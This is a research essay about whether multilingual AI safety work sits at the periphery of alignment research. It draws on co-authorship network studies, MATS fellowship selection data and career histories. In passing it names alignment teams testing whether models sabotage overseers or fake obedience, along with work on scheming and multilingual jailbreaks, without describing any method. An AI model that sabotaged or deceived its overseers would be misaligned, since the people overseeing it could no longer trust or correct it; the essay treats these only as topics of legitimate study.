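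Part of the gap between 51% and 83% is an artefact, because the papers that link two authors also help determine their labels. Two people who wrote both of their papers together get identical scores and count as a same-group pair whatever their interests. Shuffling the labels breaks this connection, so the baseline is too low.

Roytburg and Miller also don't explain where they drew the line between safety and ethics for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. They must have assigned at least some of them to one field, because anyone who has co-written a pure safety paper can't be a pure ethics author, and a comparison of only pure authors would therefore have no links between the fields. If they drew the line at 0.5, someone whose work looks like the Bengali paper counts as an ethics researcher, and two more safety terms would have made them a safety researcher.

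A second network links papers that share an author. It avoids the circularity because each paper's label comes from its own text. Its homophily is 71.2%, compared with about 52% by chance. Roytburg and Miller attribute the drop from the first network to a few authors who write with both sides, whose papers make the literature look more integrated than its researchers are. The circular labels in the first network could also explain part of the drop. The divide is real under either explanation, and 71% is the safer figure to quote.

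The two groups are also further apart in the co-authorship network than chance would predict. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author are connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. According to the preprint's appendix, the figure is 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors, so ethics researchers are connected to safety researchers slightly more often than to each other.

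Safety and ethics researchers seldom discuss each other's work either. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never refer to the other field. The 3,555 papers it studied came from two ethics conferences, an earlier collection of safety papers, and the output of 35 safety labs and individuals, including preprints. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% showed no substantial engagement.

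Of the rest, 59 papers tried to connect the problems of both fields. About 30% of these dealt with moral reasoning and none with robustness to attacks, a topic of about 20% of the papers that ignored the other field. A multilingual jailbreak study is about robustness, so it would be unusual among papers that join the two fields. A study of whose values a model should follow in Indonesia would be less unusual. These figures rely on a model's scores, which are rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers by hand, their agreement with the model was weak (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for how well a paper combined the fields), and it improved only after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

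### Whether a few people hold the network together

Roytburg and Miller also argue that collaboration between safety and ethics depends on a handful of people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many of these chains pass through the authors with the most co-authors. They then repeated the count in two kinds of altered network, one with the same co-author links but shuffled safety and ethics labels, and one with the links redrawn at random but each author's number of links unchanged.

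| Authors with the most co-authors | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (about 46 people) | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% (about 228 people) | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 1% of researchers lie on 58.0% of the short co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. They still lie on 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, because well-connected people lie on most short chains between any two groups. Only about five percentage points are therefore specific to safety and ethics. For the top 5%, the difference is less than two points.

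Roytburg and Miller also removed the 100 best-connected authors and found that none of the chains then ran through the top 1%, which they take as a sign of fragility. But this probably removed nearly everyone in a group of 46, and the top 1%'s share of the chains also fell to zero in the shuffled networks.

Roytburg and Miller's abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to "just 5% of papers". "Papers" looks like a slip, because the table and its discussion are about authors, and the matching figure is 88.1% for the top 5% of authors. The wording stayed the same when the study appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Quoting the abstract would therefore attribute these connections to about 320 papers instead of about 228 people.

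### The authors of the canon

Anna Thieser and the rest of the Columbia team chose papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers, followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and searched Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They posted their first results on LessWrong and asked readers to check the list. The 200 papers date from 2015 to 2025 and have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

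More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce the most papers, but their researchers work largely with colleagues at the same company, and universities are the most central institutions in the network. Authors with more than one affiliation, typically researchers who moved between a university and a company in mid-career, often connect the others. They make up fewer than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of the top quarter for betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others.

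Those two percentages can both be right only if at most about one in six authors has any betweenness at all. Most people in the canon seem to have written one paper in it and connect no other authors. A multilingual safety researcher with a single paper in this network would look peripheral, but so would most of the alignment researchers.

The team picked the papers for their reputation, so the list is evidence of standing. The post links to the list but doesn't break it down by language. If its papers covered languages other than English as often as safety papers at the \*ACL venues do, about 45 of the 200 would. That benchmark is high, since the list goes back to 2015 and includes topics where language hardly matters, but a count of one or two would still be considerable evidence that multilingual work has low standing.

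The team checked its selection against four reading lists. One is the syllabus of *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard taught by Barak, who also works at OpenAI. None of the 35 readings for its sessions on training, self-improving AI and scheming is about a language other than English. Few multilingual papers would fit those sessions, so a reading list on jailbreaks would be a better test.

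Ryan Kidd, who helps run the fellowship programme MATS, objected that 200 papers is quite a small number. MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and Kidd estimated that adding papers from similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Kidd also suspected that leaving them out made universities look too central, because fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions. The team promised to check the missing papers and acknowledged that fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation, which would credit a university with work done on a fellowship.

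Another reader objected that the selection reflects what a few circles treat as canonical. Thieser conceded that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked which people or institutions would balance it. The team plans to repeat the analysis on a larger, less selective set. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an August 2026 conference abstract that appears to come from the same project, still describes a purposive corpus.

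Adding fellowship papers to the list would mostly bring in core alignment research, and would probably reduce its share of multilingual work. A broad keyword search would instead add many NLP papers, and with them many more multilingual authors.

### Why both teams preferred co-authorship to citations

Both teams considered using citations instead of co-authorship and decided against it. Roytburg and Miller regard writing a paper together as the most direct sign that people have engaged with each other's research, and a citation as an imperfect sign of how someone received a paper. Citations also run in one direction, which complicates any measure of separation between groups. Thieser added that much of the work in this field appears as posts and preprints, which move too quickly for anyone to find a convincing way of adjusting citation counts for age. It is also often unclear whether a citation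 is approving, whereas co-authors have publicly agreed to share a paper.

These are good reasons if the question is who works with whom. But co-authorship misses an important part of a body of research's standing, because researchers can admire and use work by people they have never met. For example, the alignment catalogue by Anwar and colleagues cites multilingual jailbreak papers, and those citations would not appear in a co-authorship network. Both teams accept this limitation, and Roytburg and Miller describe their findings as a measure of social and institutional separation.

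Using only conference papers is a bigger limitation here. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. The conferences miss much of its work. By one count, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026, but only 34 were on scheming and deception, and 9 on control, the safe use of models that may be scheming. A network built from conference papers may leave out people who work mainly on those topics, and it can't show how far anyone is from the people it leaves out.

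### What would show that multilingual authors are peripheral

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve affiliations, including Makerere University in Uganda, Bayero University in Nigeria, Brown University and Imperial College London. None is an AI company or an alignment non-profit. Most people who publish on safety also work at a distance from alignment researchers, so this does not set multilingual researchers apart. The same count of conference papers found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026, about 16%, though it probably missed some links.

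To test whether multilingual safety authors are more peripheral than other safety authors, one could find each author's shortest chain of co-authors to anyone in core alignment research, such as anyone with two or more papers in the Columbia canon. Multilingual authors are more peripheral if their typical chain is longer, for example five steps when the other group's is three.

Such a comparison would need a network that includes preprints. It would also have to match authors by number of papers, since prolific authors have shorter co-authorship chains to everybody. Papers with very long author lists would need special treatment. If the 2026 Singapore Consensus counted as an ordinary paper, its contributors from alignment organisations and AI Singapore would all be one step apart, even if they had never spoken.

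A simpler check, which needs no network, could count how many of the 218 papers in the \*ACL survey have at least one co-author from core alignment research, and compare the English-only papers with the rest. This would take a few days, but the result might be inconclusive because only 49 of the papers cover languages other than English. If 10% of the English-only papers had such a co-author, the same rate would give about five of the 49, and a count of two or fewer would happen by chance about one time in eight.

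## Fellowships, hiring and the careers of authors

Many people enter core alignment research through fellowships, spending a few months on a project under an experienced researcher. MATS, the programme whose papers Kidd wanted in the canon, has a detailed public record of how it picks its fellows. In samples of its project groups, papers and alumni profiles, none is about a language other than English. But MATS's published figures don't show how many applicants work on other languages, so it may be turning such people away or getting few applications from them. Individual careers are easier to follow, and the best documented one runs through Cohere and Meta rather than an alignment team.

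### How MATS picks its fellows

MATS matches fellows with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research. They work together for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the summer 2026 round was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Similar programmes include Anthropic's fellowship, Astra, LASR Labs, ERA and SPAR.

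The table's numbers on that round's applicants come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of 31 analyses of the programme's application data from May 2026. The analyses are unsigned, but they seem to be working papers for planning the autumn round.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% | A language model |
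| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% | Mainly scores from language models |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 24% | Mentors |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group | 189 | 9% | Mentors |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% | Mentors' rankings |

Mentors work alone or in groups, which MATS calls streams, and each stream has its own research agenda. Applicants who get far enough choose the streams they want, and the streams rank them. Mentors therefore make the final decision, but they never saw the applications of 1,399 people, nearly two thirds of all applicants.

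According to *MATS Mentor Selection*, 12 advisers with experience in the existential safety community reviewed applications from prospective mentors for the winter 2024–25 round. MATS calls this a "chain of trust". It also limits the topics on offer, since a stream on multilingual safety needs a mentor who wants to run it and advisers who support that mentor.

### Criteria that favour people already close to alignment

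None of the published criteria mentions languages. But several favour applicants who already know alignment research, and many authors of multilingual safety papers come from NLP departments.

The empirical track, for people who run machine-learning experiments, drew 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants. Research skills make up half of its score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS counts the research part in full if the applicant's experience is directly related to the streams they want, at 85% if it is adjacent and at 60% if it is distant. An applicant with 4 points on every part before this adjustment would total 4 with direct experience, 3.7 with adjacent and 3.2 with distant.

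A study of jailbreaks in Hausa might count as direct experience for a stream on red-teaming and as adjacent for one on interpretability. A Hausa parser would probably count as distant for both. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested other discounts and found the current ones close to optimal for predicting which applicants mentors ranked. That result doesn't show whether people from distant fields do worse once they arrive, and a measure that predicts selection may not predict performance. MATS (2026) reports that a coding test predicted admission in three rounds but had no relationship with how mentors later rated the fellows.

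MATS also asks applicants to rank the risks from AI, and scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches a reference order. This is meant to find people who work on safety "for the right reasons", according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* The analysis doesn't give the reference order. If loss of control over AI comes near the top, which would fit the programme's aims, an applicant who worries most about dangerous medical advice in Hausa would lose points.

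The next table compares the share of applicants whom mentors ranked in different groups. Its other figures are from MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

| Group | Ranked | Comparison group | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth on the risk-order score | 15.1% | Lowest fifth | 3.8% |
| Has a referee at an AI safety organisation | 19.6% | Has none | 7.2% |
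| Has a referee in academic AI or machine learning | 11.3% | Has none | 7.1% |
| Applied in an earlier round | 15.2% | First application | 6.2% |

Only 250 applicants had a referee at an AI safety organisation. An author whose colleagues all work in university NLP groups is unlikely to be one of them, which is one way the separation between co-authorship networks could affect hiring. Such an author could still have a referee in academic AI, and applicants who did fared better than the average of 8.6%.

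These are associations, and someone who can name a referee at a safety organisation has usually done safety research already. The analysts also believe that the risk-order score has most of its effect before mentors see the applications, because low scorers seldom get that far. Their numbers support this only weakly. A randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time in the whole pool, and 61% of the time among empirical applicants who reached the mentors.

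MATS says applicants to the empirical track must also be able to explain why their research "meaningfully reduces frontier risk", not only whether it would make a good paper. That is easier to explain for research on jailbreaks across languages, since attackers can choose the language, than for a study measuring gender stereotypes in Marathi, however good the study.

These selection processes are all imprecise. In three earlier rounds, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so a rejection is weak evidence about the applicant and even weaker evidence about their field.

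### Languages in MATS's own lists

A sample of 14 streams that MATS advertised for 2026 covers interpretability, AI control, scheming, cybersecurity, pandemics, forecasting and the mathematics of trustworthy agents. None is about languages other than English. But MATS has about 100 mentors a round, so it has many more streams than these. If one stream in ten were multilingual, a random sample of 14 would include none nearly a quarter of the time.

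Stream descriptions also leave room for topics they don't name. In the streams that Anthropic's mentors run, alone or with people from other organisations, fellows can pitch their own projects. Another mentor wants benchmarks of how well current techniques generalise and asks for applicants whose interests are as far as possible from those of San Francisco, so a benchmark in Yoruba would seem to fit.

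Similarly, none of the 17 papers listed by MATS (six featured and 11 recent) is about safety in other languages. The closest is a February 2026 paper by the fellow Iván Arcuschin Moreno and three co-authors, who built an automatic way of finding biases that models don't mention in their reasoning. They tested six models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and the biases they found included some concerning people's Spanish fluency and English proficiency. These findings concern how a model treats speakers of a language rather than whether its safeguards work in that language.

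Seventeen papers is a small sample of MATS's more than 220. If a tenth of all MATS papers were multilingual, a random 17 would include none about one time in six. If 2% were, a random 17 would include none about 70% of the time. Reading the other 200 or so abstracts would take a day or two and show how many of the papers are multilingual.

MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* also profiles 13 former fellows. They work on topics such as interpretability, control and verification of AI agreements, and none of them works on languages. MATS picked these people to attract applicants, so the profiles are better evidence of what it chooses to advertise than of what its alumni do.

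### Why the number of applicants matters

Counting the fellows with a background in multilingual safety isn't enough to show whether they are underrepresented, because that also depends on the share of applicants with that background. Suppose a full count found 2 among 100 fellows. That would be proportionate if 2% of applicants had that background, but only a fifth of the expected number if 10% did.

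The same problem is worse with the real numbers because the groups would be so small. If such applicants made up 2% of the 2,203 in summer 2026, there would be 44 of them, and at the general offer rate of 5.7% they would receive two or three offers on average. Even with no disadvantage, they would receive no offers in about one round in thirteen.

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers the number of applicants and their education, and its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers gender and race. Neither gives applicants' countries, fields or research topics. About half of the fellows are international, according to *Applying to MATS*, but that figure is a poor substitute for this data, because a Canadian who studies English-language models also counts as international.

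MATS advertised its summer 2026 places on a mailing list of the LREC conference, which is some evidence that it wants applicants from NLP. The list's readers include many of the people who know low-resource languages best, but how many of them applied isn't public.

Location may deter some of them. MATS's *Autumn 2026* states that the programme can provide J-1 visas for the United States but no visa support for London, and that remote places depend on the mentor. A researcher in Accra with two children and a teaching post may decide against ten weeks in California for reasons unrelated to alignment research, and MATS would not know about the decision.

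### From a fellowship to a job

Fellowships can lead to jobs mainly because future employers do the mentoring. In the Anthropic stream of MATS, researchers pitch projects in the opening week. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, state their preferences and start work with the person who pitched the project. They usually end up as first author or joint first author of a paper. MATS extends the fellowships of roughly 80% of those who ask, funding them for another 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, people from this stream often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

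Since late 2021, 631 people have taken part in MATS, which reports that 75% of its alumni now work in alignment, transparency and security. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, the most common ways the programme had helped were better research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Alumni who have done well are more likely to answer such a survey, but the list is believable, and a good paper on Bengali jailbreaks wouldn't by itself provide three of these four benefits.

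Nina Panickssery moved quickly from a fellowship to a research job. Panickssery joined MATS in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. After writing a paper on steering the model Llama 2 by adjusting its internal activity, Panickssery joined Anthropic as a research scientist. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, so alignment work can do well at an NLP conference. The paper on Aya, a multilingual model, won a Best Paper Award at the same conference, and Yong Zheng-Xin was one of its joint first authors.

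Other programmes also select for fit. SPAR's *Advice for applying* warns that mentors often want very specific skills, such as a particular programming language, and that brilliant applicants can miss out because theirs don't match. Fluency in Tamil would help an applicant only if the mentor had a use for it. SPAR's most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications.

### What became of the authors

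The career of Yong, who led both *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* and the \*ACL survey, is unusually well documented. Yong's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) begins with work on language resources. From 2021 to 2022, Yong led a group that adapted BLOOM, an open multilingual model, to low-resource languages. Yong red-teamed Aya at Cohere's research arm from May 2023 to February 2024, then interned at Meta in June 2024, working on toxicity and bias in speech models. From July to October 2024, Yong also worked with Meta's GenAI Trust team, formerly called Responsible AI, on attacks that remove a multilingual model's safeguards through further training.

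Some of that work uses methods close to those of alignment research. Yong, Xiaochen Li and Stephen Bach used interpretability to work out why training a model against toxic output in one language carries over to others. But every employer on the list was building a multilingual product or model, and none of the positions was on an alignment team.

On a personal page that seems to date from 2025, Yong describes research on how training models to reason affects their safety and their use of other languages, and adds: "Actively seeking full-time research roles in industry." By then, Yong had two best paper awards and coverage in the *New York Times* and *New Scientist*. Most doctoral students near the end of their degree are looking for a job, and Yong may have found one since, so this is weak evidence that the field doesn't reward multilingual safety work.

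Zhijing Jin is much closer to core alignment research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, chose her as a doctoral fellow in 2022, while she was at the Max Planck Institute and ETH Zürich. She is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and Schmidt Sciences lists her in its AI Safety Science programme on its page *Zhijing Jin*. On the Future of Life Institute's page, also titled *Zhijing Jin*, she gives the risk of misaligned superintelligence as one of her reasons for working on safety.

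Multilingual work is only part of Jin's research. Of the 12 papers and benchmarks she names there, two have "multilingual" in the title. One tests models on moral dilemmas in many languages, and the other traces how a network represents different languages. The fellowship was for research on causality and on NLP for social good. According to a newsletter from her group, Jinesis AI Lab, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two of the group's papers, one on how further training weakens a model's safeguards and one on whether groups of AI agents can cooperate. Neither is mainly about languages. Jin's career is good evidence that multilingual work doesn't keep researchers out of the alignment community, but it can't show that the work helped her join it.

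Other people have stayed in language research. Wenxuan Zhang, the Singapore Consensus contributor, teaches at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In *Towards Inclusive AI*, a talk at the AI conference AAAI, Zhang discussed how well models perform across languages and then turned to safety, which is one part of a larger programme on multilingual models. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a former postdoctoral researcher on low-resource languages who became a Google DeepMind Academic Fellow at University College London, with full funding and mentors from Google DeepMind. The project is about linguistic diversity, so the fellowship shows that a large lab will pay for language expertise, though not for alignment.

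### From AI safety to languages

In January 2026, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, held a five-week project sprint and picked Zahraa Al Sahili's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* as an outstanding submission. Developers who fine-tune a reasoning model for safety often translate only the user's request, assuming the model thinks in English anyway. Al Sahili found that the model did better when its reasoning was in the user's language too, often even on English tests. The judges teach AI safety, so their choice is a small but direct sign of approval from outside NLP.

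Another project, Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, published in May 2026, grew out of a student society. Its narrator had worked on credit risk and fraud before going to an introductory session of the AI safety club at the University of British Columbia. Some months later, a message on the club's server brought together three people who wanted to test how a multilingual model's safety holds up under further training. The other four team members came from a volunteer network that Cohere Labs runs.

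Funding for this research is harder to trace than interest in it. A recent master's graduate, whose models had invented names when reading privacy policies in other languages, asked for funding on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects. The proposal, *Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World*, presents the research as part of "AI Existential Safety". That wording suggests what applicants think donors want to hear, but it isn't evidence that donors agreed.

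### What the career histories leave out

Career histories seldom include people who were turned down, and gaps in the available records are hard to interpret. A researcher who wrote a Tamil jailbreak paper may list no alignment post on her web page because Anthropic rejected her. She may also never have applied, because she wanted to stay in Chennai or thinks present harms matter more, or she may have started at Anthropic last month and not updated the page. Only a rejection would bear on the standing of her work, but an outside reader can't tell which of these happened. Job titles are also ambiguous, since "research scientist, safety" can mean training classifiers to block hate speech or studying whether a model fakes obedience.

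### Product safety teams or alignment teams

There is fairly good evidence that employers value multilingual safety work. Cohere and Meta both gave Yong work specifically on it, and Cohere Labs staff helped write the \*ACL survey. There is also broader commercial interest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, complained in July 2026 that safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a few languages with plenty of text. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that most benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

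It is less clear which teams want the work. Yong's time at Meta suggests that it is trust and product safety teams, which deal with harmful output in every market where a company has users. They need people who can find out why a chatbot is less careful in Indonesian. An alignment team testing whether a model will sabotage its overseers can work in English. The absence of languages from the sample of MATS streams fits this pattern, and Jin is the main exception among the people described here. But the evidence for the pattern is one detailed career and a few small samples, and Yong may just have preferred those teams.

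The Frontier Model Forum's brief suggests a possible middle ground. It covers whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with advanced cyberattacks. Labs treat these as catastrophic risks, and the teams that test for them are separate from those that filter insults. The testing teams have a reason to hire people who can check a model's answers in languages other than English, though the brief doesn't mean they will.

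Job advertisements could show which teams want people with language skills. Companies remove them once a post is filled, so someone would have to save the safety vacancies at the large labs and at Cohere on a fixed day each month, noting the team and any languages requested. If almost all the requests came from trust and product teams, that would be much better evidence of where the demand is than even a large collection of career histories.

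MATS could test its selection more easily because it already has the applications. Its analysts have used a language model to sort referees into eight types, and they could sort applicants by research topic the same way. The last five rounds drew 7,022 completed applications. If 2% came from people with multilingual safety work, that would be about 140, and at the summer 2026 rate mentors would have ranked 12 of them. At that rate, a count of six or fewer would occur by chance only about one time in 25.
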